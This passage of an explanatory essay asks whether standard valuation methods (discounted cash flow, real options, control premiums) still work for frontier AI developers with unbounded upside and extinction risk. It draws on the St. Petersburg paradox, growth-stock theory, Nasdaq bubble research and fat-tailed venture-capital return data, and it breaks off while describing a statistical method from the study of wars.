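# Valuing assets with unbounded upside and extinction risk: do the standard methods break down?

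## What do valuation methods compute, and what would count as a breakdown?

Anthropic, a developer of general-purpose AI models, began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic had warned investors that the kind of technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

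Valuation methods estimate how much a buyer should pay today for payments that may come later. Analysts mostly apply them to ordinary businesses, whose good years are perhaps a few times better than their bad ones and whose owners will be alive to spend the proceeds. Investors in a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, have to consider payoffs on the scale of the world economy and a chance that nobody survives to receive anything. Whether the usual methods still work for such a company depends on what exactly they compute.

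### From future payments to a present value

A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar in hand, because the dollar in hand can earn interest. Suppose a contract pays $110 in one year and $121 in two, and an investor can earn 10% a year elsewhere. The investor would need to set aside $100 now to have $110 in one year (110 ÷ 1.10), and another $100 now to have $121 in two (121 ÷ 1.10²). The contract therefore has a present value of $200, and the 10% is the discount rate.

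Few payments are certain, so analysts use the expected cash flow, which is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. If the second payment has an even chance of being $242 or nothing, the expected cash flow is still $121. Most people would pay less for that gamble than for a guaranteed $121, and analysts usually account for this by raising the discount rate. At 15%, the same $121 is worth about $91 today.

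Risk can also go into the cash flows. In *Valuing risk and uncertainty in the AI sector*, Lilleyman puts interest rates and sector-wide swings into the discount rate, and puts the chance that a particular company fails into the cash flows, as a scenario with a probability. An analyst who puts the same risk in both places counts it twice, which Lilleyman, an expert witness in valuation disputes, describes as one of the most common errors in those disputes.

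Companies add a difficulty that the two-year contract does not have. "Publicly traded firms do not have finite lives," writes Damodaran (2005) in *The Value of Control*, and nobody can forecast year by year forever. Analysts forecast perhaps five or ten years in detail and cover everything after that with one figure, the terminal value. If cash flows grow at a constant rate g from then on, and the discount rate is r, the endless sum collapses to a short formula:

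terminal value = next year's cash flow ÷ (r − g)

A cash flow of $100 next year, growing at 3% forever and discounted at 8%, is worth $100 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $2,000. Damodaran caps the perpetual growth rate at that of the economy the company operates in, since a company that grew faster forever would eventually be bigger than the economy.

### Why a dollar counts for more in bad times

Giving each asset its own discount rate is a shortcut. The general rule behind it is

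price = E[M × payoff]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average over all future states of the world, and M, the stochastic discount factor, is the weight on a dollar in each of those states.

Cochrane's *Consumption-Based Model and Overview* derives the rule above from an investor's decision about whether to buy a little more of an asset. Buying reduces consumption today, which the investor values at the asset's price times today's marginal utility (the extra benefit of one more unit of consumption). The reward is the payoff times marginal utility at the later date, averaged over possible outcomes and multiplied by a discount factor slightly below one for impatience. The investor keeps buying while the reward exceeds the sacrifice and stops when they are equal. Rearranging that equality gives the rule, with M equal to later marginal utility divided by today's, times the discount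 factor.

Marginal utility falls as people get richer, so M is low in a boom and high in a slump, when people have lost jobs or savings and an extra dollar is worth more to them. Cochrane's example is home insurance. People knowingly pay more for it than they expect to get back, because it pays out when their house has burned down. Shares instead tend to fall "when investors are already hungry", as Cochrane puts it in an article on macro-finance, so their prices must be low enough to offer a high average return.

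Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose next year brings a boom or a recession with equal probability, and M is 0.60 in the boom and 1.30 in the recession. Here are three assets that all pay $100 on average:

| Asset | Pays in a boom | Pays in a recession | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | $100 | $100 | $95.00 |
| Share | $150 | $50 | $77.50 |
| Insurance policy | $50 | $150 | $112.50 |

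The share's price, for instance, is half of 0.60 × 150 plus half of 1.30 × 50. The same pair of weights gives all three prices. To match them by ordinary discounting, an analyst would need a separate rate for each asset: about 5% for the bond, 29% for the share and minus 11% for the insurance.

The payoffs of the share and the insurance policy vary by the same amount, so volatility can't explain the share's low price. The price is low because of how the share's payoff moves with M. Cochrane shows that a payoff uncorrelated with M sells for its expected value discounted at the riskless rate, however volatile it is. This is the theory behind Lilleyman's advice to keep one company's risk of failure out of the discount rate.

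The rule holds even if the explanation based on consumption is wrong. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) derive it from a weaker assumption, that traders cannot make a riskless profit from nothing. That assumption normally requires M to be above zero in every state, but they point out that M could be exactly zero after human extinction, or in a world so rich that nobody lacks anything.

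### Three methods

Analysts use discounted cash flow (DCF) to value a company's expected payments. They forecast the cash flows, add a terminal value and discount both to the present. Damodaran did this in 2005 for SAP, a German maker of business software. His discount rate started at 8.68%, built mainly from a riskless rate of 3.41% and a premium for the way SAP's shares moved with the market. He forecast that yearly cash flow would rise from €671 million to €1,621 million over ten years, then grow at 3.41% a year forever. This put SAP's operating business at €31.6 billion and its shares at €106.12 each, when the market price was €122. The discounted cash flows from the ten forecast years make up only about €7 billion of the €31.6 billion. The other four-fifths or so is terminal value, even though SAP was an established, profitable firm. For a company that will spend more than it takes in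 for the next ten years, the terminal value is more than 100% of the total.

Real options methods value flexibility. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to expand, delay or abandon a project. Suppose a company can build a data center next year for $100 million, and the finished center will be worth either $160 million or $60 million, with equal probability. If the company commits now, it will gain $60 million or lose $40 million, an average gain of $10 million. If it can wait to see which case holds, it will build only in the good one, so it will gain $60 million or nothing, an average of $30 million. Leaving discounting aside, the freedom to wait is worth $20 million. A DCF that assumes the center will be built regardless leaves out this value. The option's payoff is max(S − K, 0), where S is what the asset turns out to be worth and K is the cost of going ahead. Cochrane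 lists this payoff in the same table as stocks and bonds, because the same pricing rule covers all of them.

The control premium is the extra price per share that a buyer pays for enough votes to direct a company. Damodaran estimates the value of control by valuing the company twice, once under its present managers and once under the best managers one can imagine, and taking the difference. Control is therefore worth nothing if the company is already run as well as it could be. When the investor Carl Icahn was fighting for seats on the board of Blockbuster, a video rental chain, in 2005, Damodaran valued its shares at $5.13 if nothing changed and $12.47 if the company earned at least its cost of capital, a difference of $7.34. An ordinary shareholder has only a chance of seeing that improvement, so Damodaran multiplies the difference by the probability that management will change. The shares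 were trading at about $9.50, which fits a probability of roughly 60%.

### Worth it to whom?

A price is what a buyer and a seller agree on. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price of Anthropic's new shares was $83. A share's value to an investor depends on their beliefs, wealth and other holdings. In Cochrane's model, this value ends up equal to the price because every investor trades until one more share is worth exactly its price to them. But the model assumes people can trade freely. An employee who cannot yet sell, and whose salary comes from the same company, may reasonably value the stock well below its market price.

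In court, valuers face what Lilleyman calls the question of "value to whom", because a valuation for a hypothetical willing buyer and seller can differ a good deal from one for a specific, known purchaser. Price and estimated value can also be far apart when owners are free to sell. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion, while the research firm Morningstar published a fair value of about $780 billion. Lilleyman treats these as two credible views of one business. The gap alone doesn't show whether the market price was too high or Morningstar's estimate too low.

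Value to society also includes gains and losses to people who own no shares. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put in, so someone who paid $83 for a share can lose at most $83. Other people bear any harm beyond that. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover.

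### Four ways for a valuation to fail

"The method breaks down" could mean three things. The calculation may produce no usable number, because the value is infinite or undefined. It may produce a number that deserves little weight. Or the number may be fine, but people are using it for the wrong purpose. These complaints are easy to confuse, and they call for different remedies.

A valuation method can break down by giving no finite value. The classic case is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that each possible outcome adds $1 to the average prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8). There are infinitely many possible outcomes, so the average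 is infinite, even though every prize is finite and the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

An unlimited range of payoffs does not by itself make the average infinite. Suppose the game's prizes grow by half with each toss instead of doubling: $1.50, then $2.25, then about $3.38. The prizes still have no upper limit, but the average is exactly $3. If each prize is 1.9 times the last, starting at $1.90, the average is $19, and with a multiplier of 1.99 it is $199. The average becomes infinite only once the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. The value a person places on money can also have no upper limit and still have a finite average. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér considered a player who values money by its square root, so that each extra coin adds value, but less than the one before. In Cramér's version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin,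 this player should pay about 2.9 coins. A model of an AI company can likewise have unbounded upside and a finite average.

**An undefined value.** Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, altered the coin game so that rewards alternate with penalties, both growing without limit. In their Pasadena game, if the first head comes on toss n, the player wins $2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even. Weighted by probability, the payoffs in dollars are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on. Added in that order, they total about $0.69. Adding one gain and then two losses each time, with every term still included, gives about $0.35. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity, so the game's average payoff is undefined. Cash payments to a shareholder with limited liability avoid this problem because none of them is negative, and a sum without negative terms is the same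 in any order. The problem can arise for society as a whole, because its possible gains and losses are both enormous.

An **unstable estimate** is finite but depends on something nobody can measure. The $100 cash flow from earlier, discounted at 8%, was worth $2,000 with 3% growth. It is worth $10,000 with 7% growth and $20,000 with 7.5%, and nobody knows a company's growth rate in the 2050s to within half a percentage point.

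**An accurate valuation can be used to answer the wrong question.** Suppose $83 is an excellent estimate of what one Anthropic share will bring its owner. It would still be a mistake to cite that price as evidence that the world is better off with the company than without it, and improving the DCF would not fix that mistake.

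## When does a discounted cash flow have no finite answer?

The terminal value formula, next year's cash flow divided by (r − g), is shorthand for an endless sum of discounted payments. That sum is finite only if discounting shrinks the payments faster than they grow.

Call next year's payment D. Its present value is D/(1 + r). The payment a year later is D(1 + g), discounted twice, so its present value is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). The same multiplier leads from each year to the next. When g is below r, the multiplier is below one, and the usual rule for such a series (the first term divided by one minus the multiplier) gives

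value = [D/(1 + r)] ÷ [1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r)] = D/(r − g)

This is the constant-growth formula, also known as the Gordon model. With D = $10 and r = 10%, the value is $500 at 8% growth, $2,000 at 9.5% and $10,000 at 9.9%. At 10% growth the multiplier is one, so every year adds the same $9.09 and the total grows without limit. At 12% growth each year adds more than the last. The formula then gives minus $500, which is meaningless because the rule behind it works only for multipliers below one.

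Well before the value becomes infinite, most of it comes from years that nobody can forecast. At 8% growth, 40% of the $500 comes from payments more than 50 years away. At 9.5%, 63% of the $2,000 comes from payments more than a century away.

### A growth stock as a coin game

Economists noticed the problem during the stock market boom of the 1950s. In *Growth and Common Stock Values*, Clendenin and Van Cleave (1954) remarked that they had not yet seen a share "marketed at the price of infinity dollars". In *Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox*, Durand (1957) pointed out that they had rediscovered the problem posed by the St. Petersburg game, in which the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

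In Durand's version of the St. Petersburg game, Peter, who tosses the coin, sets up a company and sells shares to Paul, the player. *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014) treats each toss as a year. The coin lands heads with probability r/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate, so the chance is 1 in 11 when r is 10%. Each time it lands tails, Paul collects that year's dividend, and the first head ends the game. The chance that Paul is still collecting in year t is 1/(1 + r)^t, which is also the discount factor for year t. Paul's average winnings are therefore the same sum as the company's DCF value, and both become infinite when the dividend growth rate g reaches r.

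In the coin version, with a first dividend of $10 and growth of 9.5%, the game pays $2,000 on average, but more than half of players receive less than $94.

The match is only arithmetical, since a real shareholder may well receive every dividend. But Durand found that the old objections to paying a fortune for Peter's game also apply to Peter's shares. One kind of objection, which concerns utility rather than the sum, is that even if the game could be played as described, Paul should not value it at its average, because extra money means less to someone already rich. The other kind is that the game could not go on as described, because Peter would run out of money. Durand calculated that, from a first payment of one dollar, 35 tails in a row would leave Peter owing more than the value of all the gold in Fort Knox.

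In the original game, Peter's limited wealth resolves the problem for most practical purposes. If he can pay at most $100 trillion, the average prize is about $47, and doubling his wealth adds only $1. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reply from Hájek and Smithson that the average is infinite again if Paul assigns any probability above zero to Peter always being able to pay, since a small fraction of infinity is still infinity. Similarly, an analyst valuing a share who gives one chance in a million to growth of r or more forever gets an infinite value, however sensible the other scenarios are. To avoid this, the analyst needs grounds for calling such growth impossible rather than just unlikely.

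### Why uncertainty about growth raises the value

Suppose that the discount rate is still 10% and the first payment $10, but growth is equally likely to be 6%, 8% or 9.9%. The three values are $250, $500 and $10,000. Their average is about $3,583, and 93% of it comes from the 9.9% case. An analyst who first averages the growth rates gets 7.97% and a value of about $492. The two answers differ because the value rises faster and faster as growth approaches the discount rate, so an increase in growth adds more value than an equal decrease removes.

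The average value can be infinite even if growth is certain to stay below the discount rate. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and growth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6% and 10%. Each time the gap between growth and the discount rate halves, the probability of growth falling within that gap also halves, but the asset's value doubles. Each halving therefore adds about $173 to the average, and the gap can be halved indefinitely. The average is infinite for the same reason as in the St. Petersburg game, even though many analysts would consider this growth forecast cautious.

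Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this effect to defend the prices of technology shares at their peak on 10 March 2000. They begin with a share priced at 50 times next year's dividend when the discount rate is 20%. A known growth rate would have to be 18% a year forever to justify that price, which sounds absurd. But an expected rate of 13.06% is enough if growth is uncertain and uniformly distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

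The value in that example is very sensitive to expected growth. The example implies growth rates from about 6.1% to 19.99%, so the highest is just below the discount rate. Growth rates above 19% have a probability of only 7% but account for 62% of the value. If expected growth is 13% instead of 13.06%, the share is worth 38 times its dividend, and if it is 13.1%, the value is infinite.

Pástor and Veronesi use the example only to convey the idea, and their full model is sturdier. It values companies relative to their book value, the owners' stake as recorded in the accounts. In late 1999 Nasdaq companies were earning less on their book value than companies on the New York and American exchanges, about 10% a year against 19%. Investors in the model expect them to earn more in the years ahead, but are unsure how much more. The expected advantage fades with a half-life of 50 years, and each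 year there is also about a 1 in 20 chance that competition wipes it out entirely. The authors explain that without the fading they would have needed an upper bound on the advantage to keep prices finite. (They tried that version too, and reached the same conclusions.)

On the peak day, the market value of Nasdaq companies was 8.55 times their book value. Suppose investors expected an advantage of 3 percentage points a year and wanted shares in general to return 3% a year more than riskless assets. The model then gives a ratio of 4.87 if they were certain of the advantage, 7.41 if their uncertainty had a standard deviation of 3 points, and the actual 8.55 if the standard deviation was 3.38 points.

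Choosing a level of uncertainty to fit the price proves little by itself, so Pástor and Veronesi checked whether the same level also fit the volatility of prices. With 3.38 points of uncertainty, the model's annual volatility is about 47%, compared with only 25% without uncertainty. Nasdaq's actual volatility was 41% that March and averaged 47% over the year. The model also fits the crash fairly well. Nasdaq's profitability fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000, which would have led investors in the model to cut the expected advantage from 3 points to 0.9. The model then predicts a fall in the ratio of market to book value from 6.9 to 3.4 over the year, and the actual ratio fell to 3.5.

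Székely and Richards (2004) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*. They concluded that if investors had analyzed and applied the paradox, they could have avoided both the run-up and the losses.

Pástor and Veronesi have the better evidence, but only for the modest claim that a rational investor could have paid those prices. The match also depends on investors having wanted little extra return for holding shares. If they had wanted 6% instead of 3%, matching the price would have required enough uncertainty to make Nasdaq about twice as volatile as it was. One would also expect volatile prices in a mania. Székely and Richards are right that the growth formula can justify almost any price, but it doesn't follow that a particular price was too high. MBI Deep Dives' *Is valuing SaaS stocks a special form of the Petersburg Paradox?*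 mentions that someone who bought Amazon in 2000 at 86.2 times its sales earned about 10% a year over the next two decades, though Amazon is the company everyone remembers, and plenty of others failed. Durand himself thought the growth-stock problem offered "no great hope of a satisfactory solution", a line that the investor Graham (1957) repeated to financial analysts within months.

### The usual repairs

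Analysts do not publish infinite valuations. They avoid them by putting limits on growth.

**High growth lasts only for a while.** According to Durand, J. B. Williams valued shares as early as 1938 on the assumption that dividends grow quickly at first and then level off. This guarantees a finite value no matter how high the early growth is. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto get a similar result with growth that fluctuates but keeps returning to a long-run average. In their model, whether the value is finite depends only on the long-run rate, so it stays finite even if growth is temporarily well above the discount rate.

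Even when the value is finite, it can vary enormously with how long fast growth lasts. Suppose again that the payment is $10 and the discount rate is 10%, but payments grow at 20% for a time and at 3% forever after. The share is worth about $431 if the fast growth lasts 10 years, $1,169 if it lasts 20, and $2,928 if it lasts 30. Knowing only that growth must end someday therefore doesn't help us estimate the value. Durand noted that astronomers gave the world about 10 billion more years. At 10% growth, each of those years would add $9.09 to the share's present value, for a total of $91 billion.

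There is a good economic reason to expect the fast growth to end much sooner. Companies have to pay for growth by reinvesting their profits. A company that earns a return R on new investment must plough back a fraction g/R of its profits to grow at g, so the value of a company with profits of E next year is

value = E × (1 − g/R) ÷ (r − g)

If R equals the discount rate r, this reduces to E/r and growth drops out. Damodaran's *Closure in Valuation* gives the example of a company with profits of $100 million and a 10% discount rate. If the company earns 10% on new investment, it is worth $1,000 million at every growth rate in the table. If it earns 12%, its value rises with growth. It is worth $1,071 million at 3% growth and, by the same formula, would be worth about $4,167 million at 9.5%. To be worth an infinite amount, a company would have to invest ever larger sums forever at a return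 above the discount rate. Durand considered this the real anomaly, since competition should push the return on new capital down towards the interest rate.

How long competition takes to erode a company's advantage is an empirical question, and it sometimes takes decades. Pástor and Veronesi found that a portfolio of the drug companies of 1954 earned 25% a year on its book value from 1955 to 1999. They picked such examples to show that long runs of high profit are possible, and they warn against relying on them. Evidence supports the claim that competition eventually erodes a company's advantage, but an analyst who assumes it ends after exactly ten years is following a convention.

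**A company's terminal growth rate cannot exceed the economy's.** Damodaran writes in *Terminal Value* that this cap is "not a debatable assumption, since it is mathematical". He is right about the cap. If the economy grew at 5% a year, a company that started with 0.1% of output and grew at 10% would account for all output in about 150 years.

But the cap keeps the value finite only if the economy's growth rate is below the discount rate, which is an empirical question. Damodaran uses the riskless interest rate as a stand-in for the economy's growth rate. Discount rates for shares are normally higher than the riskless rate, so this cap keeps g below r. His own figures show that the stand-in is rough. From 1954 to 2015, ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.93% on average, while the economy grew by 6.67% a year before adjusting for inflation. Between 1954 and 1980, growth exceeded the yield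 by more than two percentage points. An analyst who discounted a share of the economy's output at the bond rate in those years, and assumed that both rates would last, would have got no finite value. Discount rates for shares still gave a finite value because they include the extra return that investors want for bearing risk.

Damodaran also admits to using the rule to stop himself from adjusting the growth rate until he gets the answer he wants. This discipline makes sense, but it can produce odd forecasts. When he valued the brewer Heineken in September 2019, the riskless rate in euros was −0.5%, so he assumed its revenues would shrink by 0.5% a year forever.

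**Cash flows cannot exceed world output.** This limits the company's size rather than its growth rate. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion next year, output grows at 5% a year and the discount rate is 10%. A company that collected all of that output every year would be worth $100 trillion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $2,000 trillion. No company could be worth more than that, but the limit is too high to help judge a share price.

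The limit set by world output becomes useful when the analyst also assumes what share of output the company can keep. A company that keeps 1% would be worth $20 trillion, and one that keeps 0.1% would be worth $2 trillion. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's opening valuation of $1.5 trillion corresponds to cash flows of 0.075% of world output. Although output does limit the company, the estimated value is directly proportional to a share that the analyst chooses.

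The exercise is still worth doing because it turns a growth rate into a revenue figure that people can debate. MBI Deep Dives did this for an index of cloud software companies that traded at 17.7 times revenue. Under one plausible set of assumptions, the companies' combined revenue had to rise from about $80 billion to about $1.5 trillion by 2037 for investors to earn 10% a year. Readers may find it easier to judge whether customers will spend that much on cloud software than to judge a growth rate that starts at 35% and slows by two points a year.

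### If AI speeds up the whole economy

All of these limits take the economy's growth rate as given, but frontier AI developers hope to raise it. If AI increased it to 11% and the analyst kept a 10% discount rate, an asset's value could still be infinite under either a cap on terminal growth or a fixed share of world output.

The discount rate should not stay where it was, however. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, people who expect to be much richer later have less use for an extra dollar then, so they save less and interest rates have to rise. In the simplest version, with no risk, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

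r = impatience + γ × g

where g is the growth rate of everyone's consumption and γ is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. The table sets impatience at 2% and shows what investors would pay for an asset whose payments grow in step with the economy.

| γ | Interest rate at 2% growth | Price at 2% growth | Interest rate at 11% growth | Price at 11% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
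| 0.5 | 3% | 100 times next year's payment | 7.5% | no finite price |
| 1 | 4% | 50 times | 13% | 50 times |
| 2 | 6% | 25 times | 24% | about 8 times |

Economists usually assume that γ is 1 or more. If they are right, faster growth across the economy lowers the price of a fixed share of output relative to next year's payment, or leaves it unchanged. Faster growth can stop the formula from giving a finite price only if γ is below 1, and then no cap tied to the economy's growth will fix the problem.

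Risk complicates this. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the riskless rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares widens from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting such AI substantially raises interest rates before it arrives, so the direction in which rates move depends on how one models who owns what. In the 2026 model, Damodaran's two caps on growth, the economy's growth rate and the riskless rate, would be 11 percentage points apart, although they are supposed to be about the same. With a discount rate of about 20%, an asset growing with the economy would be worth around 11 times next year's payment, but an analyst who capped its growth at the riskless rate would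 value it at 5 times.

Analysts can also produce an infinite value by accident if their growth forecast and discount rate assume different futures. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that 30- to 50-year interest rates after inflation were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or the market was badly wrong. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields mostly fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. An analyst who discounted explosive AI growth at those yields would have combined the cash flows of a boom with interest rates from a market that did not expect one. Damodaran warns in *Closure in Valuation* that pairing high growth with a low riskless rate makes businesses look too valuable, and in this case the error could be unlimited.

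The Nasdaq argument weakens for a related reason. Uncertainty about growth raises a share's value most when the discount rate stays the same, which is plausible while the new technology is a small part of the economy. In a 2009 paper on railroads and the internet, Pástor and Veronesi showed that as a technology spreads, its risk shifts from being specific to particular companies to being shared by everybody, so investors demand a higher return.

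An infinite DCF value for an AI developer is therefore best read as a mistake in the inputs. Competition and the size of the economy limit the company's growth, which is enough to make the value finite if the discount rate stays above the economy's long-run growth rate. In an AI boom, whether it does depends on how people value extra wealth and how much extra return they demand for bearing risk. An analyst cannot ensure it by entering a lower growth rate in the terminal value. The year when fast growth stops, the company's share of world output and the riskless-rate cap are conventions. They always produce a finite value, but a reader who sees only that value cannot tell that ten more years of fast growth would have more than doubled it.

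## How far can a fat-tailed estimate be trusted when it is finite?

An analyst can also value a company without forecasting each year, by asking what it might be worth in ten years and giving every possible answer a probability. For a young company, most of the probability belongs to small amounts and a little belongs to enormous ones. The usual model of this pattern is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest possible value m, and the chance that the outcome X exceeds some larger amount x is

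P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. If α is 1, the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding ten times the minimum and a 1% chance of exceeding a hundred times. If α is 2, those chances are 1% and 0.01%. Chen, Hu and colleagues point out in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) that the St. Petersburg game is a coarse version of the Pareto distribution with α = 1.

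The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and then it is

mean = m × α/(α − 1)

| Tail index α | Median (multiples of m) | Mean (multiples of m) | Share of the mean from the top 0.1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 53% |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | – |

The median barely changes down the table, while the mean rises from 2 to 21 and then becomes infinite. Two analysts can agree on what a typical company will be worth and still differ by a factor of ten on the average.

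### Why past averages mislead

Suppose α is 1.1 and an analyst averages the values of 100 past companies. The true mean is 11 times the minimum, but more than half of it comes from the largest one in a thousand outcomes. About nine in ten samples of 100 contain no such outcome and average only about 5 times the minimum. The remaining samples average about 67 times the minimum, and hardly any analyst would get a figure close to 11.

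More data improves a fat-tailed estimate, but slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) measures how fast the average stabilizes as observations accumulate. With a normal distribution, averaging 100 observations cuts the typical error to 10% of the error from a single observation. Taleb's figures imply that with a Pareto distribution and α = 1.25, the error falls only to 42%. At α = 1.1, halving the error eventually takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times for the normal distribution.

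A better approach is to estimate α from the whole sample and put it into the formula for the mean. But when α is near 1, small errors in it change the result greatly. With 100 observations and a true index of 1.1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11. An estimate one standard error too high gives a mean of 5.8 times the minimum, and one that is too low by the same amount gives an infinite mean. Estimates of α may also tend to be too high. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) argues, partly from simulated data, that samples tend to make tails look thinner than they are.

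Averaging over several possible indices doesn't remove the difficulty. If α is equally likely to be 1.05 or 2, the expected value is 11.5 times the minimum, and almost all of it comes from the 1.05 case. Averaging the two indices first would give only 2.9 times the minimum. As with growth rates, any positive probability of an index of 1 or below makes the expected value infinite.

### What venture capital returns show

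Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, so their records are a natural source of estimates for α. Researchers who study these funds often quote the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index, the exponent for the chance of exceeding an amount. The figures below are all tail indices.

The European Investment Fund (EIF) examined 2,065 early-stage investments that funds it backed made between 1996 and 2015 and later exited. About 70% lost money, while the 4% that returned at least five times their cost brought in about half of all proceeds. The estimated tail index was 1.45, give or take 0.09, which implies a mean about 3.2 times the point where the tail begins. But EIF had too few observations in the tail to tell a Pareto distribution from a lognormal, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The two can look alike over the range of the data, but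 a lognormal always has a finite mean.

In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) did reject the lognormal, using 1,808 investments made through AngelList, an online platform for backing startups. The estimated tail index was about 1.3. The best investment had returned more than 100 times its cost, which would be practically impossible under the lognormal that fitted the rest of the data. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it depends on a few extreme cases, and the sample includes companies that investors had not yet sold, which AngelList generally valued at the price of their latest funding round.

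Six months earlier, Othman's *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019) had gone further, finding that returns on AngelList's winning seed-stage investments appeared to have an infinite mean. The seed stage is usually a startup's first round of outside funding. This finding is compatible with the 2020 result, because the 2020 sample mixed seed deals with later rounds and included investments only a year old. But Othman told Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that the infinite mean emerges only once a startup is a little over five years old. The deals in the study went back seven years, so only the oldest could have passed that point.

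Tax records are more complete because they include the failures. Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Some Angels Better than Others?*, used them to follow private individuals who bought into Norwegian startups between 2003 and 2018. Of the investments these people had cashed in or written off, more than a third were total losses, and only about a quarter returned more than their cost. The top tenth returned more than three times their cost and the top hundredth about fifty times, while the mean return was about twice the cost.

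If the cut-offs for those groups are three and fifty, the probability falls tenfold while the return rises about seventeenfold. This corresponds to a tail index of about 0.8, but two points give only a crude estimate, and the pattern may not continue further out. In their main table of returns, Karlsen and colleagues also replaced the most extreme half percent of values at each end with milder ones. This is a common way to keep a few observations from dominating, but when the tail is fat, those observations may account for much of the mean.

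An average of past deals can be too low because the rarest successes have not happened yet, but it can also be too high because failures are missing from the data. Investors often observe a return only when a company goes public or is acquired, so a simple average leaves out many of the companies that did badly. Cochrane (2005) corrected for this and cut the estimated mean return on venture investments from 698% to 59%.

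Estimates of the tail exponent run from 1.45 to below 1. As the exponent falls across that range, the implied mean rises from about three times the tail's starting value to infinity. The estimates also describe thousands of ordinary startups, so using them for a frontier AI developer means assuming that its prospects follow a distribution of the same shape.

### What a ceiling changes

No real company can be worth an infinite amount, so an analyst can rule out outcomes above some ceiling, and doing so can lower the mean considerably. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) gives a fitted curve with a minimum return of 0.35 times the money invested and a tail index of about 1.05, which puts the mean at 7.35 times the money invested. The paper calls unlimited returns unrealistic and reports that the highest returns of the previous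 two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times. Returns above 1,000 times account for two-thirds of the 7.35 mean, and ruling them out lowers it to 2.4. A ceiling of 50 lowers it to 1.6.

Past records make poor ceilings, however. Othman mentions that the investor Peter Thiel made about 2,200 times his money on Facebook.

Suppose a company that might become one of the largest in the world has a minimum value of $1 billion and a ceiling of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The table shows the mean value with that ceiling, with one ten times higher and with none. The means with a ceiling exclude outcomes above it and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%.

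| Tail index α | Mean, ceiling of $100 trillion | Mean, ceiling of $1,000 trillion | Mean, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.99 billion | $3.00 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.1 | $7.5 billion | $8.2 billion | $11 billion |
| 1 | $11.5 billion | $13.8 billion | infinite |
| 0.5 | $316 billion | $1 trillion | infinite |

When the tail index is 1.5, the ceiling hardly affects the mean. When it is 1, each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds $2.3 billion to the mean, because every tenfold range of outcomes contributes equally. An analyst could then be badly wrong about the ceiling and still get a usable answer. When the index is 0.5, the mean grows with the square root of the ceiling, so the choice of ceiling largely determines the valuation.

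With a ceiling in place, the mean stays finite and changes smoothly as α passes 1. At the $100 trillion ceiling, the mean is $7.5 billion for an α of 1.1, $11.5 billion for 1 and about $19.5 billion for 0.9. An error of 0.1 in either direction from 1, which would be small for venture data, still changes the estimate by a third or more.

### A method from the study of wars

Statisticians face the same problem with wars. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled the death tolls to today's population and estimated a tail index of about 0.63, which would make the average death toll infinite. The true average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive.

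Their solution is to stretch the scale so that the ceiling disappears, fit the tail, and then convert back. If y is a death toll, L the smallest toll they consider and H the world population (7.2 billion in 2015), the stretched toll is

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

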